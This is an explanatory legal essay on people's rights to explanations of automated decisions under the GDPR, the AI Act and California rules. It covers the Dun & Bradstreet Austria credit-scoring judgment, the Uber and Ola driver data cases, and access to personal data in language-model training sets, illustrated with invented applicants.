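The GDPR's test is whether a decision was solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold because it applies even if a human took the final decision. It covers decisions that a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system. High-risk uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's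 role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Loan applicants can realistically expect to use Article 86 only from 2 December 2027. Formally, the article appears to apply already, because the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026 and Article 86 is not in the chapter on high-risk systems. But it has little effect without the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Berchtold and Sauerhammer reported these dates when the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on them in May 2026, and the amendment has been in force since July.

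Someone relying on Article 86 could also face the problem OQ had, because the article covers decisions "taken by the deployer". If SCHUFA runs the scoring system and the bank only receives a number, the bank could argue that it is not the deployer, and SCHUFA could argue that it has taken no decision. The reasoning in C-634/21 would help against SCHUFA's argument, but that case interpreted a different law. The bank's argument is weaker if it feeds the score into its own AI software, as many lenders do. It is also unclear whether a table of twelve criteria and their points counts as an AI system.

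California's threshold is closer to the GDPR's. Regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2026, cover automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell a person, on request, why they used the technology, how it processed the person's data to reach its output, and how they used that output. They may leave out trade secrets.

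Human involvement takes a system outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also leave a large gap for lending, because the Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank collects from loan applicants.

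### One refusal under three sets of rules

Emre, an invented applicant, asks his bank for an 8,000-euro loan to replace his car. The bank obtains his credit score from SCHUFA, and the bank's AI software combines the score with his income and recommends a refusal. In the first version, a loan officer spends 15 minutes reviewing his payslips and existing debts, agrees with the software, and turns him down two days later. In the second version, his score is below the bank's cut-off and the software refuses him within seconds.

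| Who would have to explain, and under which rule | Loan officer decides | Software refuses by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCHUFA, under the GDPR | Probably, unless it shows that the score was not decisive | Yes |
| The bank, under the GDPR | No firm duty | Yes |
| The bank, under Article 86 of the AI Act | Yes, realistically from 2 December 2027 | The same, except where the GDPR already gives him the right |
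| A Californian lender, under the state's regulations | No | In principle from 2027, but the exemption for financial data will usually prevent it |

In the first version, the GDPR is the only one of the three that could help Emre today, and only against SCHUFA. He would get an explanation of his score, which might show that an old unpaid phone bill had lowered it most. He would not learn how the loan officer had weighed the score against his payslips. Article 86 would entitle him to that information but would not oblige the bank to explain how SCHUFA calculated the score, so he would need both rules to understand the refusal fully.

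If he lived in California, he would do better to rely on federal credit law, which requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Europe is moving the same way for consumer loans. Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive, which lets consumers ask the lender to explain a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a loan officer made the final decision.

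## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

A person harmed by an automated credit score can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the GDPR does not define that phrase. It could mean anything from a general leaflet about scoring to the complete formula. In 2019, an Austrian phone customer known in court as CK won a ruling that she was entitled to this information. She then had to go back to court because the company and the authorities disagreed with her about what it had to include.

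### A refusal over ten euros a month

In the dispute that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment.

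D&B had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In October 2019 the court found that CK could not understand from this information how D&B had arrived at its forecast. It concluded that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to give proper reasons for not telling her more.

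The information D&B sent to CK showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down because D&B had assessed her as a bad risk for 10 euros a month. D&B had apparently not explained the calculation that led to the refusal.

The ruling became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, to make D&B comply. The city refused. It thought D&B had already done enough, although the company had sent nothing further since losing. CK sued the city, and the Administrative Court in Vienna now had to specify what D&B owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed:

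- the personal data that D&B had used to build each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had given CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 counts alike.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With such a list she could have tested the explanation, because it is much harder to invent a formula that produces a year's worth of people's scores than one that produces a single person's. But the list would have contained other people's data, and D&B claimed that its method was secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court put its questions to the Court of Justice, which waited for its own SCHUFA judgment and then answered on 27 February 2025.

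### What the judges required

The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned mainly from the purpose of the information. Article 22 lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and they can do neither well without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it reached.

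The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result. The words "actually applied" rule out a general account of how scoring works. In CK's case, they also mean D&B must explain the profile that led to her being refused. If that profile differed from the score D&B sent her, D&B must explain the difference too.

The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, adds that they must also be able to understand how the data "have been used". The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a controller cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

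A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because few people could follow either. This reasoning is about whether people can understand the explanation, and the judges did not say that a formula must always stay secret.

As an alternative, the judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Because the judges said only that the national court "could" accept it, other forms of explanation remain possible, and a national court may ask for more.

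The Court of Justice only partly answered the Vienna court's question about whether the person must be able to verify that the explanation is true. The Vienna court reasoned that otherwise a controller could send false information and the right would be worthless. The judges replied that people can check the accuracy of their own data through the ordinary right to a copy. They did not say that people must also receive the means to test the explanation, or adopt the expert's proposed list of other people's scores.

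### One refusal explained in three ways

Jana, an invented applicant, wants a phone contract. An invented credit bureau scores her with this formula:

score = 600 − 40 × (late payments in the past two years) − 15 × (changes of address in the past five years) + 4 × (years since she opened her oldest bank account)

The phone company accepts anyone who scores 520 or more. The bureau's file on Jana contains two late payments, three changes of address and a five-year-old bank account. Her score is 600 − 80 − 45 + 20 = 495, and the company turns her down.

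Jana has moved only once, but the bureau recorded the same flat in her file under three spellings and counted each as a new address. With one move she would have scored 525 and got the contract. Whether she discovers the mistake depends on the letter she receives.

| Letter from the bureau | What Jana can check or contest | What she cannot tell from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bare formula | Whether the bureau counts things it should not, and the arithmetic, if she also gets her data | How far she was from acceptance, because the cut-off is not in the formula |
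| A list of factors: late payments lowered her score most, changes of address came next, and the age of her account raised it slightly | Whether it is fair to count changes of address, and what her file contains under each heading | Whether a correction would have reversed the refusal |
| A counterfactual explanation: with one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 535 and been accepted | The two late payments, knowing that removing one would be enough | That her changes of address count at all |

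The letter that gives only the formula is the most useful of the three to someone who can do the arithmetic and has her data, but only because the formula is so short. A bureau's real formula would probably contain coded factors and conversion tables, and most applicants would learn nothing from it.

The counterfactual letter is the easiest to understand and act on. If Jana paid one of the two bills on time, she knows that proving it will get her the contract. But although the letter is accurate, it leads her away from the mistake, because she will go through her old bills and may never look at the addresses.

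A copy of her data would show her the three addresses, which would help if she had some reason to think they mattered. She is best off with the copy, the list of factors and a counterfactual for each factor, which is roughly what the Wiesbaden court ordered for the SCHUFA applicant later in 2025.

### When inputs interact

In Jana's formula, each input has the same effect whatever the others are, but in many modern models the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose the bureau adds a rule that takes a further 30 points off anyone with at least two late payments and at least three changes of address. Jana now scores 465. One fewer late payment would raise her score by 70 points to 535, and one fewer change of address would raise it by 45 to 510. Both changes together would raise it by 85 points, less than the 115 that the two separate effects add up to.

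A list of factors is now harder to write honestly. The extra 30 points come from the combination of late payments and moves, so the bureau must choose how to divide them between the two, and different choices give different numbers. The problem is small with three inputs, but with a thousand there are 499,500 pairs that might interact in this way and more than 166 million groups of three. A large neural network does not store such combinations as a printable list of rules, because their effects are spread over its parameters.

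Explanations of such models therefore usually come from probing. A program feeds the model slightly altered versions of Jana's data, records how the score changes, and looks for small changes that would reverse the refusal. In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer name two such methods, Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations and Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which can be used with any type of model.

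A counterfactual found in this way can be exactly right, since the bureau can check it by running the altered data through the model. But it reveals little about why the model produced its result. Suppose the model counts late payments more heavily against people in Jana's district than elsewhere. The letter would still be correct that one fewer late payment would have been enough. But Jana would not learn that someone with the same record in another part of the city had got the contract, which is the fact she would most want to raise in a complaint.

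Langenbucher and Bauer are more worried about choice. Current tools allow a lot of flexibility in generating counterfactuals, so a company can pick the examples that make its decisions look best. In the original version of Jana's score, three truthful statements were available:

- one late payment fewer would have been enough
- two changes of address fewer would have been enough
- a bank account seven years older would have been enough.

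The last explanation gives her nothing to act on and few grounds to object. The second prompts her to ask why a phone company should care how often she moves, and whether the rule penalises young people and tenants. A bureau that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to prefer the last explanation, and an outsider without access to the model can hardly detect this choice.

Langenbucher and Bauer do not cite a bureau that has done this. They argue from incentives and from the company's position as the only party that can produce the explanation. But CK's experience somewhat supports their general distrust, because the information she received contradicted the result that had harmed her.

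They also criticise the judges for treating the formula as useless to consumers. Mathematical methods can simplify a complicated model enough for an expert, and sometimes a consumer, to understand it, but whoever applies them needs the model. In their view, the judgment therefore leaves no market for experts who could audit a scoring system and support people in court. This slightly overstates the judgment, since the judges held only that a formula alone is not enough. But the practical effect is much the same, because a consumer who asks for the formula for her expert can't point to any passage that entitles her to it.

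Their remedy is a neutral intermediary, probably a government or regulatory body, that could inspect the model directly, write explanations in a standard form and send them to people on request. A standard form would limit the bureau's freedom to choose. For Jana, it might require stating the smallest change in each input that would have reversed the refusal, which would take three sentences. For a model with a thousand inputs, someone would still have to decide which to leave out.

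### Trade secrets

A credit bureau sells predictions, and it can lose business if competitors learn how to make the same ones. EU law protects such knowledge if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. How much of this knowledge an explanation would reveal depends on the kind of explanation and the model.

Langenbucher and Bauer distinguish global explanations, which cover how the whole system behaves, from local ones, which cover a single result. A global explanation may reveal a trade secret, but it is typically impossible to reconstruct the system from a local one.

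Simple scores are an exception. Jana learns from her letter that one late payment lowered her score by 40 points. If two other applicants learn how many points a change of address and a year of account history count for, the three can work out the starting value of 600 from any one of their scores and so have the complete formula. The trade secrets argument is therefore strongest for additive scores, which are also the easiest to explain well. SCHUFA has since published every point of its additive score, so at least one large bureau evidently does not need to keep its formula secret.

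D&B did not need to argue in detail that trade secrets justified a refusal, because Austrian law already largely supported that position. Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act excluded the right of access, as a rule, whenever an answer would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or of someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision. A member state cannot fix the result in advance, because trade secrets and the right of access have to be weighed against each other case by case. The Court also repeated the statement in the GDPR's preamble that such considerations should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

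They set out a procedure in place of the general bar. It also applies if an explanation would reveal personal data about other people:

1. The controller claims that some of the information it would have to give contains a trade secret or other people's data.
2. It hands that information to the supervisory authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides.
4. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the information or part of it.

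The judges took the procedure from an earlier case about evidence in civil proceedings, in which a court could look at other people's data itself before deciding whether to pass them to the opposing party. Under this procedure, D&B could give the Vienna court its formula, and even the list of other people's scores, without giving them to CK.

The procedure weakens the objection considerably. The staff of a supervisory authority have a duty of professional secrecy, so a bureau can submit its model without making it public. The procedure also partly resolves the question of whether an explanation is true, which the judges had left open, because someone outside the company can now compare the explanation with the model.

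Having an authority or court review the withheld material has drawbacks for the applicant. She has to trust a comparison that she cannot see, and whoever makes it has to understand the model. The Vienna court needed an expert just to decide what to ask for. It is also unclear when the company must submit the material. Read literally, the judgment requires this as soon as the company withholds anything. If companies wait until someone complains, people who never complain will get only what the company chose to tell them.

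The procedure also departs from the EDPB's view that other people's rights limit only the copy of the data, because the judges weighed trade secrets against the explanation as well. CK thus defeated the Austrian bar, but the judgment confirmed that a company's trade secrets can count against an explanation in an individual case.

### Gaming

A bureau might also object that people who know how a score works will manipulate it. The judgment contains no separate exception for this, so a company withholding details for this reason would probably have to present them as a trade secret. The worry is plainly justified for some systems, such as the anti-cheat software in the EDPB's example, and fraud detection is similar.

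Credit scores are different, as the three inputs to Jana's score show. To improve her record of late payments, she has to pay her bills on time, which is what the phone company wants. She cannot make her bank account older, although she could keep an old one open that she no longer uses. But she could stop reporting her new address when she moves, and her score would improve without any change in how reliably she pays.

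The objection is therefore strongest for inputs that are correlated with poor payment but are not themselves instances of it. Applicants also have the most reason to contest these inputs. A bureau that fears manipulation of its address rule can disclose the rule and lose some accuracy, withhold it and make it harder for Jana to find the two addresses that don't belong in her record, or stop using it.

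Jana gets her explanation after the refusal, when the late payments are in the past, and a counterfactual shows only what would have helped her. If the formula were published, all future applicants could see what would help them before they apply. Anyone who accepts the gaming objection therefore has a reason to prefer individual counterfactuals to published formulas, despite the weaknesses that Langenbucher and Bauer describe.

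### How Austria and Germany applied the judgment

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote a circular and asked the economic chamber to pass it on to credit bureaus. The authority said that it would apply the judgment immediately. It wrote that a blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the answer had to concern the individual case. A bureau that relied on trade secrets would have to make the information available to the authority. The authority also treated paragraph 4(6) as contrary to EU law and reminded bureaus that it could fine them for breaching the right of access.

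The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025, in another person's complaint against a credit agency. PPC Land (2025) reported that the complaint dated from December 2018 and reached the court in 2020, after the authority had failed to decide it within six months. The agency had sent the complainant three pages of information. It denied making automated decisions and claimed that no specific score existed for the complainant.

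It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent scores to enquiring companies in 2016 and 2018. The scores, 2.02 and a "traffic light" value of 2, both stood for very good creditworthiness. The complainant could not have learned this from the three pages. This is the clearest evidence in the Austrian cases that people need someone who can check a company's own account.

The agency also relied on trade secrets, but it did not specify which information was secret or submit any of it, although the court asked repeatedly. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. A company that merely asserts secrecy will therefore lose, even if it has a secret worth protecting. The court also objected to purposes as vague as "providing credit information" and "providing marketing information". The agency had data from address publishers that it could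 lawfully use only for marketing, so it had to say which data served which purpose. Otherwise, nobody could check whether marketing data had been used in a score.

In September 2025 the authority decided against KSV1870, another Austrian credit bureau, in proceedings supported by the privacy organisation noyb. According to the redacted decision published by noyb (2025), the bureau breached Article 22 by automatically calculating and passing on the complainant's "RiskIndicator". It also failed to tell him unprompted that it made automated decisions, and it answered his access request inadequately. The authority prohibited the bureau from scoring him for such decisions without his consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

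German courts have differed on how detailed an explanation the judgment requires. The LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held in April 2025 that a credit bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets do not justify withholding this information. It also accepted that people can claim compensation for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes. The higher court in Stuttgart, by contrast, refused to order disclosure of the specific weights.

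Both positions have some support in the Luxembourg proceedings. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that the Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, read the GDPR as requiring a description of the criteria and their weighting. The judges did not use the word "weighting" in their definition, but they did not exclude it either. The dispute matters to someone like Jana because a bureau that must state the weights has much less room to choose a flattering counterfactual.

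Since December 2025, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof has held in several rulings that people can use the right to an explanation only if an actual decision has been made about them. CK would still qualify because an operator had refused her a contract. The complainant in the May 2025 case, whose only known scores were very good, might now find it difficult to get an explanation.

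## Uber and Ola drivers: access to the data behind automated management

Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola use automated scoring systems each time they offer a driver a trip, and they use the record of each trip in later decisions. In 2020 a group of drivers, most of them British, sued both companies to see these records and have the decisions explained. They filed in Amsterdam because both companies control driver data from the Netherlands, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

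The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British drivers' union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers request their data, backed the cases. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action. They were already known for their UK Supreme Court case against Uber, which they won in February 2021 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

### How the app manages a driver

*Het arbeidsrechtelijk lot van de Uberchauffeur* (Seghrouchni, 2021) describes the rules of Uber's app in the Netherlands. Drivers could accept, ignore or refuse a trip, but the app logged them out after they ignored or refused three offers in a row. Uber could block drivers who cancelled more than 20 percent of the trips they had accepted, and remove those whose average rating fell below 4.5 out of 5.

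Uber allocates trips by what it calls batched matching, which uses data on all the drivers, not just the nearest one. Suppose two passengers order within seconds of each other. Amir is 2 minutes from the first and 3 from the second, and Bea is 4 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. If the app sent the nearest driver to whoever ordered first, Amir would take the first passenger and Bea the second, for a total wait of 11 minutes. An app that considers both orders together sends Bea to the first passenger and Amir to the second, which cuts the total to 7. Amir loses the trip two minutes away, and he can't find the reason in his own file because the decision depended on Bea's location.

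The real system may use many factors besides distance, and the drivers wanted to know which ones. They also asked about "upfront pricing", which calculates the price of a trip before it starts. Ola kept a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver, and it made automatic deductions from drivers' pay.

Companies can also train the software on the same records. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a 2026 summons, a foundation linked to the campaign alleges that Uber built its pay and allocation systems by training algorithms on large amounts of drivers' data. If so, drivers' data are used both to train the systems and to run them, as Marta's are.

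### What the drivers asked for and what they got

The district court decided three cases in March 2021: one about access to Uber's data, one about accounts Uber had closed, and one against Ola. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three on 4 April 2023 and gave the drivers most of what the lower court had refused.

| What the drivers wanted | What the courts decided | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
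| Trip records | Partly granted: Uber could blur where trips began and ended | Passengers' privacy |
| Ratings for individual trips | Granted, in a form that does not identify the passenger | The rating is about the driver, but a passenger gave it |
| Internal profiles and performance tags | Granted on appeal | They are data about the driver, even if only staff see them |
| Ola's deductions from pay | Main criteria granted in 2021 | An automated decision that costs the driver money |
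| Ola's fraud score and earning profile | Explanation granted on appeal | The company uses them in automated decisions |
| Uber's allocation and pricing logic | Refused in 2021, granted on appeal | The courts disagreed about how seriously the systems affect drivers |
| Explanation of closed accounts | Refused in 2021, granted on appeal to three of four drivers | Uber had not shown that a human really decided |

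The first three rows concern the right to a copy. A tag in a driver's file seems clearly to be the driver's data under the reasoning in Peter Nowak's exam case, since staff attach it to record a judgement about that driver.

The other rows concern the logic of automated decisions, and to get access to it drivers first had to show that Article 22 applied. The district court saw no proof that allocation and pricing had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported a complaint from ADCU and Worker Info Exchange that drivers had to prove a company had subjected them to automated decisions before they could ask how those decisions worked. Ola's deductions were the exception. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) described the ruling on them as the first time a court had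 recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision.

The appeal judges also required an automated decision with serious effects, but they found that more decisions qualified. For these, the companies had to name the factors the system considered and their respective weight "at an aggregated level", and the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, argues that this amounts to a real explanation, whereas some scholars had read the GDPR as promising only a general description in advance.

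For Amir, an aggregated answer might be that pick-up time counts most, followed by the expected length of the trip. He could then contest a factor he thinks is unfair. He still wouldn't know why Bea got the passenger around the corner last Tuesday, and an honest answer to that question would include Bea's location.

### Did a human really decide?

Uber uses software to detect patterns that suggest fraud, and may then close the driver's account, which it calls deactivation. Four drivers who lost their accounts and income this way challenged the closures. Article 22 applied, and Uber owed them an explanation, only if the software rather than a person had made the decisions.

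Uber told the courts that a specialised risk team in Krakow investigated the software's signals and that employees made the decision. The district court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges wanted evidence that the review could have changed the outcome. They drew on the European regulators' guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

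For three of the four drivers, the court found that Uber's human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court, 2023, the chambers of a barrister who worked with the drivers). According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), nobody had heard the drivers before closing their accounts, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

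A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether anyone speaks to the driver. A driver's trips regularly run longer than the app predicted, and the software flags this as fare padding. A reviewer in another country sees detours on the GPS trace and agrees, as does a second reviewer. Neither knows that the city closed a bridge that month, which the driver could have told them. More reviewers would not have helped, because they would have seen the same data without learning about the closure.

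The burden of proof strongly affected the outcome. A driver in Birmingham cannot find out what happens in a Krakow office, so requiring him to prove that no real review took place would have defeated nearly every claim. The German Federal Court of Justice later dealt with a similar problem in the SCHUFA cases by presuming that a score had been decisive.

The judges tied the explanation to solely automated decisions. A company can therefore avoid having to explain its software by giving its reviewers time and authority and letting them talk to drivers. Drivers would then get a fairer procedure but lose their claim to an explanation of the software's logic. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even where a human signs off. He also finds the judges' argument from the English and French texts unconvincing, since "at least in those cases" can refer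 to automated decision-making in general. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš hoped that this approach would prevail, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since taken a stricter view.

None of these rulings restored a driver's account. A separate judgment, published in April 2021, ordered Uber to reinstate dismissed drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had accused them of, among other things, irregular trips and installing software to manipulate the app. Uber did not defend the case, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule after hearing both sides.

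### The companies' objections

Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the GDPR because their real aim was to get evidence about their employment status and material for collective bargaining. Both courts rejected this, because a request is not abusive just because the person making it also has another motive. This mattered to Worker Info Exchange, which planned to pool drivers' data in a trust.

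To protect their trade secrets, Uber and Ola relied on a provision of Dutch law that lets a controller refuse access where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The appeal judges held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information. The Court of Justice took much the same position two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

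The same answer largely resolves the platform security concern that drivers who understood the fraud checks would evade them. If Ola tells drivers that cancellations after pick-up raise the fraud score, it reveals little that a dishonest driver couldn't guess. The exact number of cancellations that triggers an investigation is more sensitive, but the judges' standard does not seem to require Ola to disclose it.

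Passengers' privacy was the companies' best argument, and the courts gave it the most weight. A trip record can show where a passenger lives, and a passenger who gave one star may not want an angry driver to know it. Even with names removed, a driver who had four trips that day may guess who gave the rating. Blurring locations can also make the records less useful to drivers. An error of 300 metres at each end hardly matters on a 30-kilometre trip to the airport, but on a one-kilometre trip it can make it impossible to check whether the app measured the distance correctly.

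### What Uber disclosed and what the drivers did with it

Winning the appeal did not immediately get the drivers an explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling for two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, equal to 146 days at the 4,000 euros it set for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union, an interested party, also reports that the judge asked whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

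In December 2023 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 10 million euros for making access requests hard to submit and for gaps in its privacy information. It found that drivers had to go through too many steps in the app to reach the request form, and that the wording of those steps did not lead them there.

The trip records proved more useful than the explanations. WIE International obtained records through access requests and commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to use them for a preliminary estimate of lost earnings. Oxera concluded that Uber's automated system had reduced the hourly earnings of 48 percent of the drivers in the Dutch dataset, costing them an average of 7,508 euros a year. In the UK dataset, the share was 66.7 percent and the average loss was 5,337 pounds.

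These figures call for caution. The claimant paid for them, and drivers who suspect they are losing money are probably more likely to request and share their data, so the datasets may not represent drivers in general. Oxera itself estimated that more than half of the Dutch drivers did not lose out. It is also hard to separate the effect of an algorithm from the effects of changes in demand or in the number of drivers. But without access requests, only Uber would have the records needed to produce the estimate it disputes.

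The foundation now wants a court to stop Uber from automatically setting pay and allocating trips, make it destroy the driver data it used for its models, including for training, and award damages. The claim covers anyone who has driven at least one trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. WIE International still complains that drivers do not know exactly which data Uber uses, what it concludes from them and how this affects their pay. More than five years after the first judgments, drivers can show roughly what happened to their income but not how the system produced it.

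Workers elsewhere have used access requests in a similar way. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls the right a de facto tool of discovery, meaning a way to get evidence from the other side before a trial. It cites the first Italian case in which a court recognised a platform worker as an employee, where the worker used the answer to an access request as evidence. Such evidence may now matter more in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:5029* (2021) had treated Uber's drivers as employees subject to "modern employer authority" exercised through the app. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected employee status for all drivers as a group, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). A driver who still claims to be an employee will probably have to rely on the details of his own work, and Uber holds most of those records.

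### Two laws pulling in different directions

The EU's Platform Work Directive closes the gap that Metikoš described, at least for platforms. It entitles people who work through platforms, whether employees or self-employed, to an explanation of decisions that an automated system has taken or supported. Only a human may close their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still urging them to do so.

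The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposal for the European Trade Union Institute, a research body close to the unions. According to Turki, they took four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including the Uber and Ola cases, and asked how each would have ended under the amended law. They concluded that similar outcomes would become harder to achieve.

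An employer or platform could resist a request by arguing that the worker wants the data for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. Uber made essentially this argument in Amsterdam and lost. Faced with such an argument, workers might have to word their requests more precisely, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information that the company already has. On the employers' side, the *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) from BDA, Germany's national employers' confederation, describes employees who make access requests to push up their severance pay and then offer to drop the requests for money.

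Second, the amendment would widen Article 22's exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, a worker can argue that an automated decision was not necessary because a human could have made it just as well. Under the amendment, that argument would no longer be enough, so Uber could defend automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts with drivers.

The second change would weaken drivers' access rights less than it first appears. A decision that is lawful because a contract requires it is still an automated decision, so the company would still have to explain it and the driver could still contest it. Platforms might also have less reason to pretend that a human had decided. But drivers could no longer argue that the decision itself was unlawful, which is the basis of the collective claim against Uber.

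The study is a legal thought experiment by an institute with a clear interest, and judges might read the new wording more generously than the institute expects. The wording may also change. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, but in early October the groups in the European Parliament still disagreed widely, according to netzpolitik.org's news page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

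## Language models: finding one person in the training data and the model

Uber could find a driver's records because every driver had an account. The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no accounts for most of the people mentioned in its training text. It copied much of that text from the open web, and many of those people have never dealt with the company.

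Ines, a hypothetical translator, asks a language model developer, "Was I in your training data, and what does the model hold about me?" Her name appears in a local newspaper's report on a half marathon, and several other people share it. Fifteen years ago, when she was 16, she also described her epileptic seizures on a patient forum under the username kestrel77. The developer copied pages from the web, cleaned them into a dataset and trained a model on it, and now stores what people type into its chatbot. It would have to search the copied pages, the dataset, the model and the chat logs for Ines, each in a different way.

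### The raw crawl

A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, copies each page and follows the links it finds. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July and open for comment until 30 October, distinguish crawls with fixed criteria from open-ended ones. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) explains that the list of addresses keeps growing in an open-ended crawl, so the developer may know little about whose data it has collected.

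A developer that still has the crawl can search it as plain text. Searching 1,000 terabytes takes just under three hours if 100 machines each read one gigabyte a second. The search will find the newspaper report, along with pages about people who share Ines's name, but it will miss the forum posts unless she mentions kestrel77. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, therefore recommends in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) that developers tell people in advance which details would help to find them, such as a username or an image.

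The developer can give a precise answer if it has kept the address of each page. The CNIL expects developers that scrape the web to keep full addresses as well as domain names, so that they can pass them on. A developer that reuses someone else's dataset should record who compiled it. The EDPB considers the original scraper and a developer that buys its dataset to be, in principle, each responsible for their own use of the data, so Ines may have to write to both.

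But the developer may have deleted the crawl after cleaning it. The EDPB lists deleting data promptly among the measures that help a developer justify scraping, so a company that follows this advice can truthfully tell Ines that it no longer has the pages. To reconcile deletion with the right of access, the CNIL suggests keeping some information about sources where the material is already public and doing so creates no further risk.

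Ines will also ask only if she suspects that she is in the data. Organisations that obtain personal data indirectly must normally inform the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. According to PPC Land, the EDPB's draft applies this exception to twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers, but not to a closed group of 5,000 recent participants whose names and e-mail addresses are in the data. Even where the exception applies, the developer must publish a notice on its website. The law firm blog post *Regulating the irreversible* (privacyworld.blog, 2026) describes such a notice as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one".

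### The filtered dataset

Before training, developers remove duplicates, spam and broken pages. They may also run filters that recognise the format of a telephone or social security number, as the EDPB recommends, and replace names with placeholders. If the developer does this to the newspaper report, the text will describe a 31-year-old translator from a small town who came third in the half marathon. A search for "Ines" will find nothing, but her neighbours would recognise her at once.

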